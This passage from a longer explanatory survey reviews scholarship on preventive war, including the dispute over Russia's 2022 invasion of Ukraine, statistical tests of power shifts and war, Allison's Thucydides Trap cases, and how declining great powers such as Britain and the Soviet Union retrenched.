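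Quester also objects to Reiter's inclusion of Korea. China joined a war that was already under way, and Quester doubts that this should count as preemption or preventive war. Reiter calls China's intervention preemptive, while Posen calls it preventive.

### How important must the motive be?

Levy's objection that the label mixes up a cause with an outcome matters a great deal for counting. Anyone counting preventive wars has to decide how much of a war's cause must be preventive, whereas counting wars by their casualties only requires setting a threshold.

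The number of preventive wars depends on how large a role the preventive motive must have played. Levy knows of no war for which the motive was sufficient. His own standard is that it must have been the primary cause, which requires historians to rank the causes. If it is enough that some leader had the motive, the list could become very long.

Levy prefers to treat the preventive motive as a factor that can be stronger or weaker in any decision. This lets researchers look for the motive in decisions against war as well, and then ask how often leaders who had it attacked.

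### The dispute over Ukraine

Scholars disagree about whether Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a preventive war, even though they mostly cite the same events. Posen argues that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, probably attacked to stop Ukraine from joining NATO, which would have brought American military power to Russia's border. He takes the theory of preventive war as valid and checks whether the Russian case has the features he would expect. He finds all of them, including fear of NATO among Russian officials generally, some factual basis for that fear, and a belief that the chance to act was disappearing.

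Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, argue that Putin wanted political control of Ukraine because he believed it belonged to Russia. In their account, he turned to full-scale war as a last resort, after political, diplomatic and economic means and the smaller war he began in 2014 had failed.

| Evidence | Posen | Goldgeier and Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's 2008 statement that Ukraine would become a member | The start of a process that gained momentum | A compromise that put off membership indefinitely |
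| Western arms and training for Ukraine | They made a later attack harder and membership likelier | They helped Ukraine defend itself without joining |
| Russian complaints about NATO | Signs of a reasonable fear | One grievance in a long list of perceived slights |
| Putin's claims that Ukraine is not a real country | Too little is known to judge how much they mattered | Signs of the main cause of the war |

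Posen's method can show that the invasion is consistent with preventive war, but it is less useful for ruling out other explanations. He might find most of the same features if Putin had been mainly an imperialist who also disliked NATO. Evidence that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't is more useful. *Plan Z*, an article published by Marine Corps University, looks for such evidence on four issues and each time finds that it is hard to reconcile with a government mainly seeking security.

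Goldgeier and Taylor point out that Russia has forced its language and curriculum on schools in occupied areas, and that its peace terms include demands about Ukraine's official language, political parties and church. Fear of NATO doesn't explain these demands well.

They also point out that in early 2025 Putin rejected an American proposal that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in the bargaining model a declining state rejects even a good offer if it doesn't expect the other side to keep to it. Three years of fighting may also have changed what Putin wanted. A similar doubt applies to German chancellor Olaf Scholz's assurance before the invasion that Ukraine would not join for thirty years, because he could not bind his successors.

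In both accounts, Putin thought it was better to act now than later. Goldgeier and Taylor write that he thought time was running out and that Russia would "lose" Ukraine. They disagree with Posen about what Putin was afraid of losing. Levy limits preventive war to military responses to a shift in military power, so by his definition only Posen's account describes a preventive war. Under a wider definition that includes responses to a loss of influence or status, both might.

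In a later exchange, Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen's *Correspondence* (2026), Posen said that the war probably had several causes and that Putin acted preventively at least in part. That would be enough to code the war as preventive if the motive only has to be present, but not if it has to be the main cause. So far, the evidence that imperial aims were the main cause looks stronger. Lindley's rule would probably exclude the war regardless of Putin's fears, because Russia was trying to change the status quo by force.

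### Wars that did not happen

To find out what share of power shifts end in preventive war, a researcher also needs a list of cases in which a preventive war could have happened but did not. These cases have no war dates or casualties to identify them by, so the researcher has to decide what "could have happened" means.

One approach uses figures for armies, populations and economies to list every pair of states whose relative power changed by more than a set amount. This finds declines that nobody wrote about at the time, but the list depends on how the researcher measures power. Lebow and Benjamin Valentino multiplied each country's GDP by its population. By this measure, Lebow reports, Russia became the leading power in the early 1700s and remained so until the United States passed it in 1895. People at the time thought the leading power was France, and later Britain. Governments are unlikely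 to have gone to war over a shift in power they hadn't noticed.

The Correlates of War data, the standard source for such studies, also miss some shifts that badly frightened governments. Levy says they do not adequately capture the Trans-Siberian Railway, the Russian army reforms that worried Germany before 1914, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 or Iraq's nuclear program. This is a problem for statistical work such as Douglas Lemke's. A list based on these data would have too many slow shifts that worried nobody and too few sudden ones, so it would probably make sudden shifts look safer than they are.

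Researchers can instead search the archives for occasions when leaders discussed an attack, as Mulligan did for the years before 1914. They then know that somebody had the motive. But their list will leave out declines in which nobody suggested war and, if Quester is right, probably many of the democracies' plans too.

Whichever approach the researcher takes, the definition of an opportunity can greatly change the rate. In the imaginary history above, 12 of 400 shifts ended in preventive war, a rate of 3%. Suppose the two states were hostile and the declining state was strong enough to win in only 100 of those shifts. If only those 100 count as opportunities, the same 12 wars give a rate of 12%. If leaders seriously discussed an attack in only 24 shifts, and only those count, the rate is 50%.

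Leaving friendly states out of the count can make preventive war look more common, because two states that never fought tend to look friendly afterwards. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that nobody would consider preventive war without political hostility, so it could never have happened between Britain and the United States. Yet the Office of Net Assessment's study cites evidence that British naval planners, including the future head of the navy, John Fisher, considered how to keep the American fleet from growing into a rival. Britain then had about 40 first-rank battleships and the United States had three. A researcher who left this pair out would miss a case of restraint.

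Researchers also have to decide how many non-events to count in a long decline. German leaders turned down military pressure for war in 1909 and 1912 and went to war in 1914. Counting each decision gives two refusals and one war, while counting the rivalry as a single case gives only one war. Statistical studies usually count dyad-years, with one case per pair of states per year. The 400 shifts in the table would give 10,000 dyad-years and a 0.12% chance of preventive war per year.

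Even a complete list of power shifts would leave out those that a threat of attack prevented. Fisher repeatedly leaked his thoughts about attacking the German fleet, assuming that this would discourage Germany from building it, but Germany built it anyway. If the leaks had worked, there would have been no shift to list. If such warnings do work, the shifts on the list will tend to be the ones that declining states were less willing to fight over, and the share that ended in war will understate the risk to a rising state that ignores a warning.

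## Do statistical studies find that power shifts lead to war?

The first statistical studies of power shifts tested power transition theory, in which the rising state usually starts the war. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, the most powerful state builds an international order that suits its own interests. A state dissatisfied with that order can do little about it while it is weak, but it may fight to change the rules once it is about as strong as the leader. Organski and Kugler therefore expected war near parity, or rough equality of power. Older balance-of-power thinking held instead that equality keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning.

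In a preventive war the declining state attacks, ideally while it is still well ahead. Power transition theory instead expects the rising state to attack, and the timing is hard to explain, because a rising state gains by waiting and has no obvious reason to stop waiting at parity. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a student thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites the political scientist William Reed's answer that governments find it hardest to judge each other's strength and will when they are near parity. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it would make parity dangerous whichever state was rising.

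Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product and studied the great powers from 1860 to 1975 in periods of about twenty years. Among the strongest states, which they called contenders, war broke out in 5 of the 10 cases in which one state was overtaking another, and in none of the 10 cases without an overtaking. A 50% chance of war within two decades is an enormous risk, but the estimate comes from very few cases, and they aren't independent because a world war draws in several pairs of states at once. When Organski and Kugler looked at all the major powers instead of just the contenders, they found no significant relationship.

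### Later tests of power transition theory

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to this test. They repeated it with a different procedure and data set, and found a link between overtaking and war both among the three or four strongest states and among all the major powers. Their result was significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong less than one time in twenty, but the significance level doesn't show how large the effect is.

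In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, Lemke and Werner (1996) extended the theory to smaller states. They divided the world into many hierarchies, each with its own leading state, and tested the theory on pairs of major powers and some pairs of minor ones. They grouped states by estimating how far each could send an army, allowing for terrain. Fogg notes that the evidence for how fast armies could travel included missionary records.

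They also needed a sign that the challenger was dissatisfied, and used extraordinary military buildups. They found that war was significantly more likely when two states were near parity and the challenger was building up its forces faster than the leader. This finding fits power transition theory and preventive war about equally well, because a declining state has a stronger motive to attack when its rival is arming at an extraordinary rate, whatever the rival wants. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to know who started the war.

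Fogg examined this with a much larger data set of more than 571,000 observations, covering nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001. He concluded that the revisionist state does not always, or even usually, provoke the war in a power transition. If he is right, Organski and Kugler correctly identified a dangerous situation but were often wrong about who attacks. Deciding which side is revisionist is as hard here as it was for Lindley, so the finding needs support beyond this one student thesis.

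Fogg also found that faster shifts make war more likely, which agrees with the bargaining model. He had seen reasons to expect either result, since a fast shift closes the declining state's window of opportunity quickly, while a slow one keeps the two states near parity for longer and gives them more occasions to fight.

The link between parity and war may not be causal. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that the link comes from how states form. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that become independent together often start with similar strength, and they may also have an unsettled border. If they then fight over the border, a statistical study will show a correlation between parity and conflict even though parity didn't cause the fighting.

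Gibler tested this with several indicators of the conditions under which states entered the international system. Each one alone eliminated the relationship between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force, and most never become wars. Gibler found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

He also points out that differences in capability between states hardly change over time. Most pairs of states near parity therefore stay near it, so comparing equal pairs with unequal ones reveals little about what happens when power shifts. His criticism weakens power transition theory much more than the theory of preventive war, which doesn't require parity.

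In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject power transition theory almost completely. They find that power transitions are remarkably rare, have mostly been peaceful, seldom come from differences in economic growth, and are more often the results of wars than their causes. The last finding is a problem for any test that counts overtakings and wars within the same twenty years. If a state loses a war and then falls behind the winner, the period contains both a war and an overtaking, but the war came first.

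How rare power transitions are depends on how one measures power. Lebow and Valentino's measure ranks Russia first from the early 1700s until 1895, so by that measure no change in the leading power could have contributed to the Napoleonic Wars. Their evidence about motives is stronger. They find that when rising and dominant powers did fight, neither side was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order. That finding contradicts Organski and Kugler however one measures power, but it is compatible with a declining state fighting out of fear for its own safety.

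### Allison's sixteen cases

In the best-known count of power shifts, twelve of sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century ended in war. The count comes from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a project led by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, and covers cases in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

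The project counts a war no matter which side started it, so its figure of twelve out of sixteen (75%) is not a rate of preventive war. In the file's account, France started a recognizably preventive war against the Hapsburgs. After Charles of Spain became Holy Roman Emperor in 1519, King Francis I feared encirclement and pushed his allies to invade Hapsburg lands to try to reverse Charles's rise. In the next two cases, the rising power attacked. The Ottomans invaded Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. Sweden landed an army in northern Germany in 1630, although its king, Gustavus Adolphus, told his parliament that he was acting pre-emptively against a Hapsburg threat.

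Labeling a state as rising can also obscure a preventive motive. The case file lists Germany before 1914 as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one, while Levy and Copeland treat Germany as a declining power that feared Russia. Both descriptions can be correct, since a state may be gaining on one rival while losing ground to another. The file also lists Japan in 1941 as a rising power, although Levy counts it as declining.

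Most criticism of the project concerns how Allison's team chose the cases. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team looked in leading histories for competition between major rising and ruling powers, then checked each case against specialist accounts. The team says it tried to include every such case since 1500, so selection bias is not the usual problem. This defence works only if historians are equally likely to describe two powers as competitors whether or not they went to war. They probably aren't, because a rise that nobody resisted gives historians less to write about, and they may never call the two states rivals.

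If the team overlooked eight peaceful power shifts, the rate of war would fall from 75% to 50%, and if it overlooked twenty-four, the rate would fall to 30%. The Belfer Center admits that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so nobody can check a definitive list to see how many cases are missing. It was also looking for more cases, including regional rivalries, for a second phase of the project.

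Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project in 2025 similarly complain that it never formally defines "rising" and "ruling" power in a way others could apply. They would also measure the quality of relations between the two states instead of whether they went to war. That change might be useful for studying rivalry, but it would not help estimate the chance of an attack.

The lack of a comparison group seems at least as serious. The Ottoman and Hapsburg case includes wars from 1526 to 1699. Two neighbouring empires could easily have fought in those 173 years without any power shift, especially when European rulers fought often. To show that the shift mattered, Allison would need to compare such cases with similar pairs of great powers whose relative power was stable over equally long periods. By the project's count, only 6 of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 meet its criteria,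 so most wars have had other causes or involved less powerful states.

Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, adds that other causes of war may explain the pattern. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* gives the example of alliances. Ten of Allison's sixteen cases involved alliances, and nine of those ended in war, compared with three of the six without alliances. Rival explanations like this are easy to find in sixteen cases but hard to confirm. Even if alliances made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 12% of the time.

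Hanania notes that Allison knows about this objection and lists the small size of the data set among the criticisms he answers in an appendix called "Seven Straw Men". The sixteen cases are not a random sample, but even if they were, they would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

### Tests of the preventive motive itself

Lemke wrote in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) that there had been no general statistical studies of how common the preventive motive is or whether it makes war more likely. He defined the motive in a way he could measure, counted how often it was present when wars began, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was frequently present in pairs of major powers and in the other kind of pair he studied, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

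These two findings are compatible. The motive may often be present when wars begin, but it doesn't help predict war if it is just as common when peace continues.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached a different result. They argue that a proper test must measure how leaders expect the balance of power to change, not only observed power. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war. When a state's estimated chance rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. The theory of preventive war predicts both the higher risk of war and which state starts it.

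Schub's *Unfair Fights* tests where in a power shift the danger is greatest, using rivals that were trying to get nuclear weapons. It finds that the risk of conflict is greatest when a much stronger state faces one that is weak in conventional forces but rising, and that approaching or passing parity is not especially dangerous. Schub explains this partly by the losses from fighting, which depend on the starting balance of power, and partly by the value of certainty. If a state that is almost sure to win today waits, it loses that near-certainty as well as a few percentage points in its chance of winning.

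This contradicts Levy's view that a state with an enormous lead has less reason to attack a weak opponent. Schub's cases may not be typical, since a nuclear weapon can make a weak opponent dangerous in a single step. His results also include conflicts short of war, so they do not show that stronger states usually start preventive wars. They are still evidence against using parity as the warning sign.

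*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, finds the smallest effect. It tests whether a shift in power next year makes a militarized dispute more likely this year, using pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were close together or included a major power. To calculate a shift, the chapter takes the ratio of the two states' power in each year, divides the smaller ratio by the larger, and subtracts the result from 1. If one state has 10% of the world's capabilities and the other rises from 5% to 6%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67 and the shift is 0.17.

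Shifts that large are uncommon, and the median shift is only 0.05. The effect on disputes is statistically significant but negligible in practice. It is also hard to interpret, because a dispute that starts this year may lead one side to arm next year and so cause the shift. The calculation also doesn't account for which state is rising, and a tiny state that grows from 0.1% to 0.12% of world capabilities counts as much as a great power that also grows by a fifth.

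### Why the results differ

A successful preventive war can remove the evidence of its own cause. If the declining state attacks and wins, the rising state never becomes as strong as its rival feared, and a researcher who looks at later figures will see no rise. This can also happen when the attacker doesn't win. German leaders in 1914 feared the Russia they expected to face in 1917, but by then Russia was in revolution and its army was falling apart. Anyone who measured Germany's fear by Russia's later power would conclude that Germany had nothing to worry about.

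Bell and Johnson's use of forecasts avoids this mistake. But a statistical forecast differs from a leader's expectation, because it can't account for a secret reactor and may include a trend that nobody in the government has noticed. Duan, in *Power transition in process* (2025), argues that dominant states often find it hard to identify a challenger, partly because a rising state may be accommodating to avoid provoking them. Any data set will therefore include some shifts that no declining state was thinking about, which would make the average effect look smaller.

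The two tests also measured different things. Bell and Johnson looked at whether the declining side started a war, while Lemke looked at whether the motive changed the probability of war. The studies could both be right if rising states are cautious, as Levy expects. Suppose that in a stable pair each state has a 0.05% chance of starting a war in a given year. During a power shift, the declining state's chance rises to 0.08% and the rising state's falls to 0.02%. The declining state has become 60% more likely to attack, but the total chance of war is still 0.1%. If real wars follow this pattern, a power shift changes who starts wars more than how many there are.

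There may also be too few wars to detect a moderate effect. Suppose a study covers 20 wars, and the preventive motive is present half the time and doubles the risk of war. On average, about 13 of the wars would begin while the motive was present. A result significant at the 5% level would require at least 15, which would happen only about 30% of the time, so the study would usually miss the effect. Adding thousands of peaceful years would not help much, because the number of wars would still be small. Lemke's failure to find a consistent effect is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one.

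The measure of power is another likely reason for weak results. Most of these studies use the Correlates of War project's Composite Index of National Capability or a similar measure. The index averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population.

The index is reasonable for a long industrial war, but it reacts slowly to the changes that frighten governments most. If a country's share of the world's military spending rises from 4% to 5%, its score rises by only a sixth of a percentage point. A first nuclear weapon affects the score only through the money and resources used to build it. This helps explain why the sudden shifts that Levy lists do not show up in the data.

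Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the capability ratio, the standard measure of two states' relative power, was barely better than random guessing at predicting who would come out ahead in a militarized dispute. They then used machine learning on the same underlying data to make a measure that was about ten times better. When they put the new measure into 18 earlier studies that had controlled for power, it usually improved the fit.

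Carroll and Kenkel also repeated a study of power and the distribution of benefits using the better measure, and the study's conclusion was overturned. Conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was also much stronger. This is evidence against the parity hypothesis, but it fits a bargaining model, because a strong state with a small share has the most to gain from force. It doesn't directly test whether states fight because they expect to decline, since the measure estimates who would win today rather than in ten years.

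The results also depend on which pairs of states a study includes. Most pairs have no real chance of fighting each other. Fogg gives the example of Nicaragua and Madagascar, whose relative power could change completely without either government caring. Including thousands of such pairs makes war look very rare and can hide an effect among real rivals. But leaving pairs out can exclude real rivals. Lemke's regional groups separate China from India because of the Himalayas, although the two fought a war in 1962. Fogg instead gives every pair a degree of relevance based on power and distance. *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, which extends Lemke's data, covers only major powers from 1816 to 1992. This avoids irrelevant pairs but leaves fewer wars to study.

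### How a real effect can leave war rare

The risk of war between any two states in a given year is very low. If each of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 had involved one pair of states, and Fogg's 571,000 observations covered the same period, the chance of a war starting between a given pair in a given year would have been about 1 in 6,000, or 0.017%. The true figure is higher because many wars involved several pairs, and higher still for neighbours and great powers. But the risk would remain small even after a large percentage increase.

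The table uses an invented baseline risk of 0.1% per year for a pair of states with a real possibility of conflict, and it assumes the risk stays constant for 25 years.

| Effect of the power shift | Chance of war per year | Chance of war within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Doubles the risk | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Triples the risk | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| Multiplies the risk by ten | 1% | 22% |

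A power shift that tripled the risk of war would be an important cause of war, and a statistical study with enough data would detect it. But about 93% of such shifts would not be followed by war within 25 years. Fewer than 7% would end in preventive war, because some of the wars would have happened anyway and the rising state would have started others.

Allison's 75% can also be converted to a yearly risk. His cases vary in length, but if a typical one lasts fifty years, a constant risk of about 2.7% per year would give a 75% chance of war at some point. That yearly risk is far above the baseline in the table, as one would expect from a list of the most famous rivalries in modern history. But even if we accept Allison's figure completely, the chance of war in the next five years would be about 13%.

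## How have great powers in decline behaved?

Most great powers that have declined since 1870 have cut back their commitments instead of fighting to keep their position. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, call this retrenchment. It can include closing distant bases, holding down military spending, handing responsibilities to allies and staying out of quarrels.

They count a great power as being in "acute relative decline" if it loses a place in the ranking by share of economic output and the change lasts at least five years. They found eighteen cases. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives these results:

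| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The declining state retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 |
| War broke out close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 |
| A retrenching state regained its old rank | 6 of 15 |
| A state that did not retrench regained its old rank | None |

The last two rows are weak evidence that retrenchment helps a state recover. If fifteen states retrenched, only three are left to compare them with. Even if those three had the same 40% chance of recovering as the others, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of them recovered.

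Retrenchment was usually modest. Over five years, the average declining state reduced its military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1%. Its military spending rose by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others. Declining states were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute.

The states that fell fastest retrenched most. Copeland expected roughly the opposite, writing that the more severe a state's decline, "the more severe its actions are likely to be". But his theory is about dominant military powers, and many of the states in this count were not dominant.

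MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book revised the list to sixteen cases among nine great powers. The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019) quotes a tally in which thirteen of the sixteen retrenched, two kept their existing policies and one expanded.

The book also classifies declines by depth. A decline is shallow if the state's share of the great powers' combined GDP falls by less than two percentage points in five years, and deep if it falls by more than four. In a review of the book, *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, Ma Xiangbo (2020) points out that the two deep declines the book studies closely fit its theory least well. Russia after 1903 avoided thorough reform at home, and France after 1925 couldn't build alliances strong enough to contain Germany. Both states retrenched less effectively than the theory predicts, but neither chose preventive war.

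MacDonald and Parent argue in *Twilight of the Titans* that war rarely solves a declining state's problem. A shallow decline isn't threatening enough to justify the risk of war. A deep one usually comes from domestic economic and social weaknesses, which a military victory won't fix. The rival may also slow down without a war, because fast growth causes trouble at home and new commitments use up resources.

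Ma fairly objects that the book mostly explains which form of retrenchment a state chooses, and doesn't explain when a state would choose preventive war instead. Two of the sixteen states, Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987, were unusually belligerent, but neither started a preventive war.

### Problems with the count

Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) notes that Britain is the declining state in six of the sixteen cases and Germany the rising state in eight. The cases are therefore not independent, and the results may reveal more about British policy than about declining states in general. The article also argues that losing first place matters much more than slipping from third to fourth, because the leading state sets the rules for everyone else.

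Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to measuring decline by GDP alone. On this measure neither the United States nor China has declined, although many Americans thought their country was declining in the 1970s and China had a catastrophic famine around 1960. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is objective and that other measures don't work across different periods. Zelikow would instead list the occasions when a country seriously debated its own decline. He thinks this could triple the number of cases and would still support MacDonald and Parent's argument. But his Chinese examples are mixed. During the famine Mao's government broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India, whereas after the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution it retrenched and reconciled with the United States.

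The timing of the cases seems a bigger problem. A state enters the list when a rival passes it, but a preventive attacker is supposed to act earlier, while it is still ahead. Many of the states on the list had already missed their best chance to attack. Zelikow notes that the GDP measure leaves out Germany's fear of decline in 1914, the case that matters most to Levy and Copeland. If each case began when leaders first feared decline, the list might contain more wars.

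Zelikow argues that Russia's successful retrenchment after its defeat by Japan in 1905 helped produce the power shift that made 1914 dangerous. Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its national income reached 97% of Britain's, and in 1912 it began the arms program that frightened Germany. The recovery also made Russian leaders, who had backed down in several Balkan crises, more willing to stand firm in the next one.

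MacDonald and Parent counted only wars close to the change in rank and found one to four in eighteen cases. The Belfer Center, for Allison's project, counted wars at any point in a long rivalry and found them in twelve of sixteen cases. If the rivalries lasted fifty years, Allison's figure comes to about 13% over five years, which is within MacDonald and Parent's range of 6% to 22%. Both counts include wars that the rising state started.

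Eighteen cases can't rule out a substantial risk of preventive war, even if none of the declining states started one. If the true rate were 15%, eighteen independent cases would still have about a 5% chance of including no preventive wars, and these cases are not independent.

### When rising states help a declining one

In *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, Shifrinson (2018) argues that, contrary to the bargaining model, rising states don't always use their new strength to demand more. The essay summarizes the theory in his book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, which predicts a rising state's behavior from whether the declining state would be useful against other great powers and whether it still has strong conventional forces.

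| | Declining state has strong forces | Declining state has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against other powers | Limited help | Full support |
| Not useful against other powers | Gradual pressure | An all-out effort to end its great-power status |

A declining state is most useful to a rising state if the rising state faces other threats, if geography lets the declining state help against them, if the declining state might recover, and if there is support at home for cooperating. If the declining state has a strong army, an all-out effort to bring it down becomes too dangerous, but full support also seems unnecessary.

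Shifrinson's example of support is American policy toward Britain after the Second World War. In 1945 and 1946 the United States haggled over a loan and refused a formal alliance. When British military strength collapsed in early 1947, the United States had no other strong partner in Western Europe against the Soviet Union, and it began giving Britain large amounts of aid.

Shifrinson thinks the Soviet Union also tried to support Britain for a while. Larson, in the roundtable *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, doubts this because Stalin was demanding a share of Italy's former colonies and a base on the Turkish Straits, both of which would have weakened Britain in the Mediterranean. In the same roundtable, Stacie Goddard objects that a rising state's actions are often hard to classify. This makes the theory harder to test, since a historian can describe the same restraint as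 help for a rival or as caution.

If Shifrinson is right, a declining state that expects to be useful to the rising state has less reason to fight. But its leaders would have to know which other powers will threaten the rising state in twenty years, and they can't. His theory is also hard to reconcile with advice that declining states spend less on their armies, because a state that is of no use to its rival has the greatest need for strong forces.

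### Britain gives way to the United States

American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, but Britain's main concessions to the United States came more than twenty years later. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana to arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States would determine the border itself and resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. The British cabinet gave way early in 1896. The arbitrators later awarded Britain most of the disputed land, so Britain's real concession was accepting an American right to intervene.

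In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of a future canal across Central America, which left the United States free to build and fortify one alone. In 1903 a British judge on the tribunal that settled the border between Alaska and Canada sided with its American members, which infuriated Canadians. Within a few years the Royal Navy had moved most of its ships out of American waters and the last British garrisons had left Canada.

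The usual explanation for Britain's concessions to the United States is that Britain had worse enemies. France and Russia were allies by 1894 and competed with Britain in Africa and Asia. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and from 1899 to 1902 Britain was fighting the Boers in South Africa. The German fleet and the Boer War can't explain the retreat over Venezuela, which came before both. *Twilight of the Titans* (MacDonald and Parent, 2018) adds that even the cuts Britain made after the Boer War were not aimed mainly at Germany until much later. So if worse enemies explain the first concession, they were probably France and Russia.

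Distance and the likely losses from a war also favoured giving way. The United States could not easily threaten the British Isles, but it could invade Canada, and Britain depended on American food and cotton, so a border in the jungle was hardly worth a war. The Caribbean also met both conditions in the political scientist Kyle Haynes's theory of retrenchment. As Parent summarizes it in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, a declining state should retrench earlier where a compatible successor can maintain order, and faster in regions that matter less to its security.

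Shared language and elected government probably made the United States look like a compatible successor, but they don't explain the timing, because the two countries had come close to war in 1861 despite having both. Other threats and low stakes seem to explain more. Still, all these causes favored the same choice by Britain, so this case alone can't show how much each one mattered.

As the United States grew stronger, it asked for more and Britain kept conceding, much as the bargaining model predicts. Salisbury saw this happening and regretted that Britain had not fought a preventive war. In 1902 he wrote to a colleague that Britain might have reduced American power to a manageable size by intervening in the Civil War, and that a nation doesn't get such a chance twice.

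But Britain's potential losses were limited. The United States didn't seize Canada, and Goddard notes that it had no particular reason to undercut Britain where Britain was still dominant. She is therefore puzzled that Shifrinson classes nineteenth-century American policy toward Britain as an all-out effort to bring it down. The model treats everything two states value as one prize, but Britain and the United States were disputing only a small part of what Britain cared about. Britain may also have held back because it was too late to fight. In the 1890s it had far more battleships than the United States but little chance of winning a land war in North America.

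This is the best-known example of a graceful decline, but Defense One calls it the only peaceful change of leading power in history.

### The Soviet Union retrenches

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, when the economy was falling further behind the West. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States to eliminate a class of missiles. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops, and by February 1989 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall later that year, he didn't use force to save them. MacDonald and Parent's data show the Soviet Union of 1987 as belligerent, perhaps because it was still fighting in Afghanistan and most of the retrenchment came later.

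Shifrinson argues that the United States was cautious while Soviet forces in Europe looked strong and pressed its advantage once they no longer did. In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration pushed for a united Germany inside NATO and opposed any new European security organization that might have preserved Soviet influence. Jeffrey Taliaferro, another roundtable participant, adds that Bush declined Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15–20 billion. The United States eased the pressure in the summer of 1991, when American officials began to worry about a disorderly collapse and the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons.

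Larson doubts that Bush set out to weaken the Soviet Union. She draws on a book in which two of his officials, Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, write that Bush wanted Gorbachev to succeed and that public pressure inside the two Germanys drove events. She also points out that the final decision to admit Eastern European states to NATO came later, under President Clinton.

For the commitment problem, what happened to the Soviet position matters more than Bush's motives. Shifrinson argues that American officials informally assured Soviet officials in 1990 that NATO would not expand eastward, then backed away from those assurances during the negotiations. If he is right, the episode closely resembles the broken promise in Fearon's theory.

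Yet the Soviet Union did not fight, which fits two explanations. Gorbachev may not have foreseen the losses that are supposed to make a declining state attack, since his request for a loan suggests that he expected a partnership. Or he may have foreseen some of them but thought that a war between nuclear powers would be far worse.

Gorbachev's retrenchment also helps answer the objection that accommodation works only when a worse enemy is near. He faced no enemy worse than the United States, yet he retrenched anyway, so a declining state can hold back without such an enemy. The United States then treated him much less generously than it had treated Britain after 1945, when it wanted help against the Soviet Union. A common enemy may therefore matter more to how well accommodation turns out than to whether a declining state tries it. Britain's accommodation of Germany in the 1930s shows that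 it can turn out very badly.

The Soviet decline may have ended less peacefully than it seemed to in 1991. Taliaferro traces Russia's later interference in Ukraine to resentment over how the Cold War ended, and Posen thinks the 2022 invasion was at least partly preventive. A count that includes only wars close to the change in rank would exclude a war that began thirty years later.

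## Can the bargaining model itself explain why preventive wars are rare?

The bargaining model predicts so many preventive wars partly because of its simplifying assumptions. In the first section's worked example, where the whole flow is worth 10, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.6. Fighting now is worth 5.6 to it and waiting at most 5.32, a difference of only 0.28. The rising state can expect only 2.4 from the war, so it has a strong reason to avoid it. Political scientists have since changed the assumptions one at a time, and most of these changes would prevent the war in the example.

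### Keeping the shift small

The rising state in the example can't give away any of its strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) drops this assumption. In its two-period model, the states can also divide a stock of military resources, and each state's share determines its chance of winning in the next period. If both states know all the numbers, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been.

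In the worked example, the rising state could scrap enough weapons that its rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.65. Waiting would then be worth up to 5.68 to the declining state, so it would not attack. The rising state would give up half of its growth in power and end up with 4.4 instead of 2.4. It wouldn't have to promise to be generous later, because having fewer weapons would limit what it could demand.

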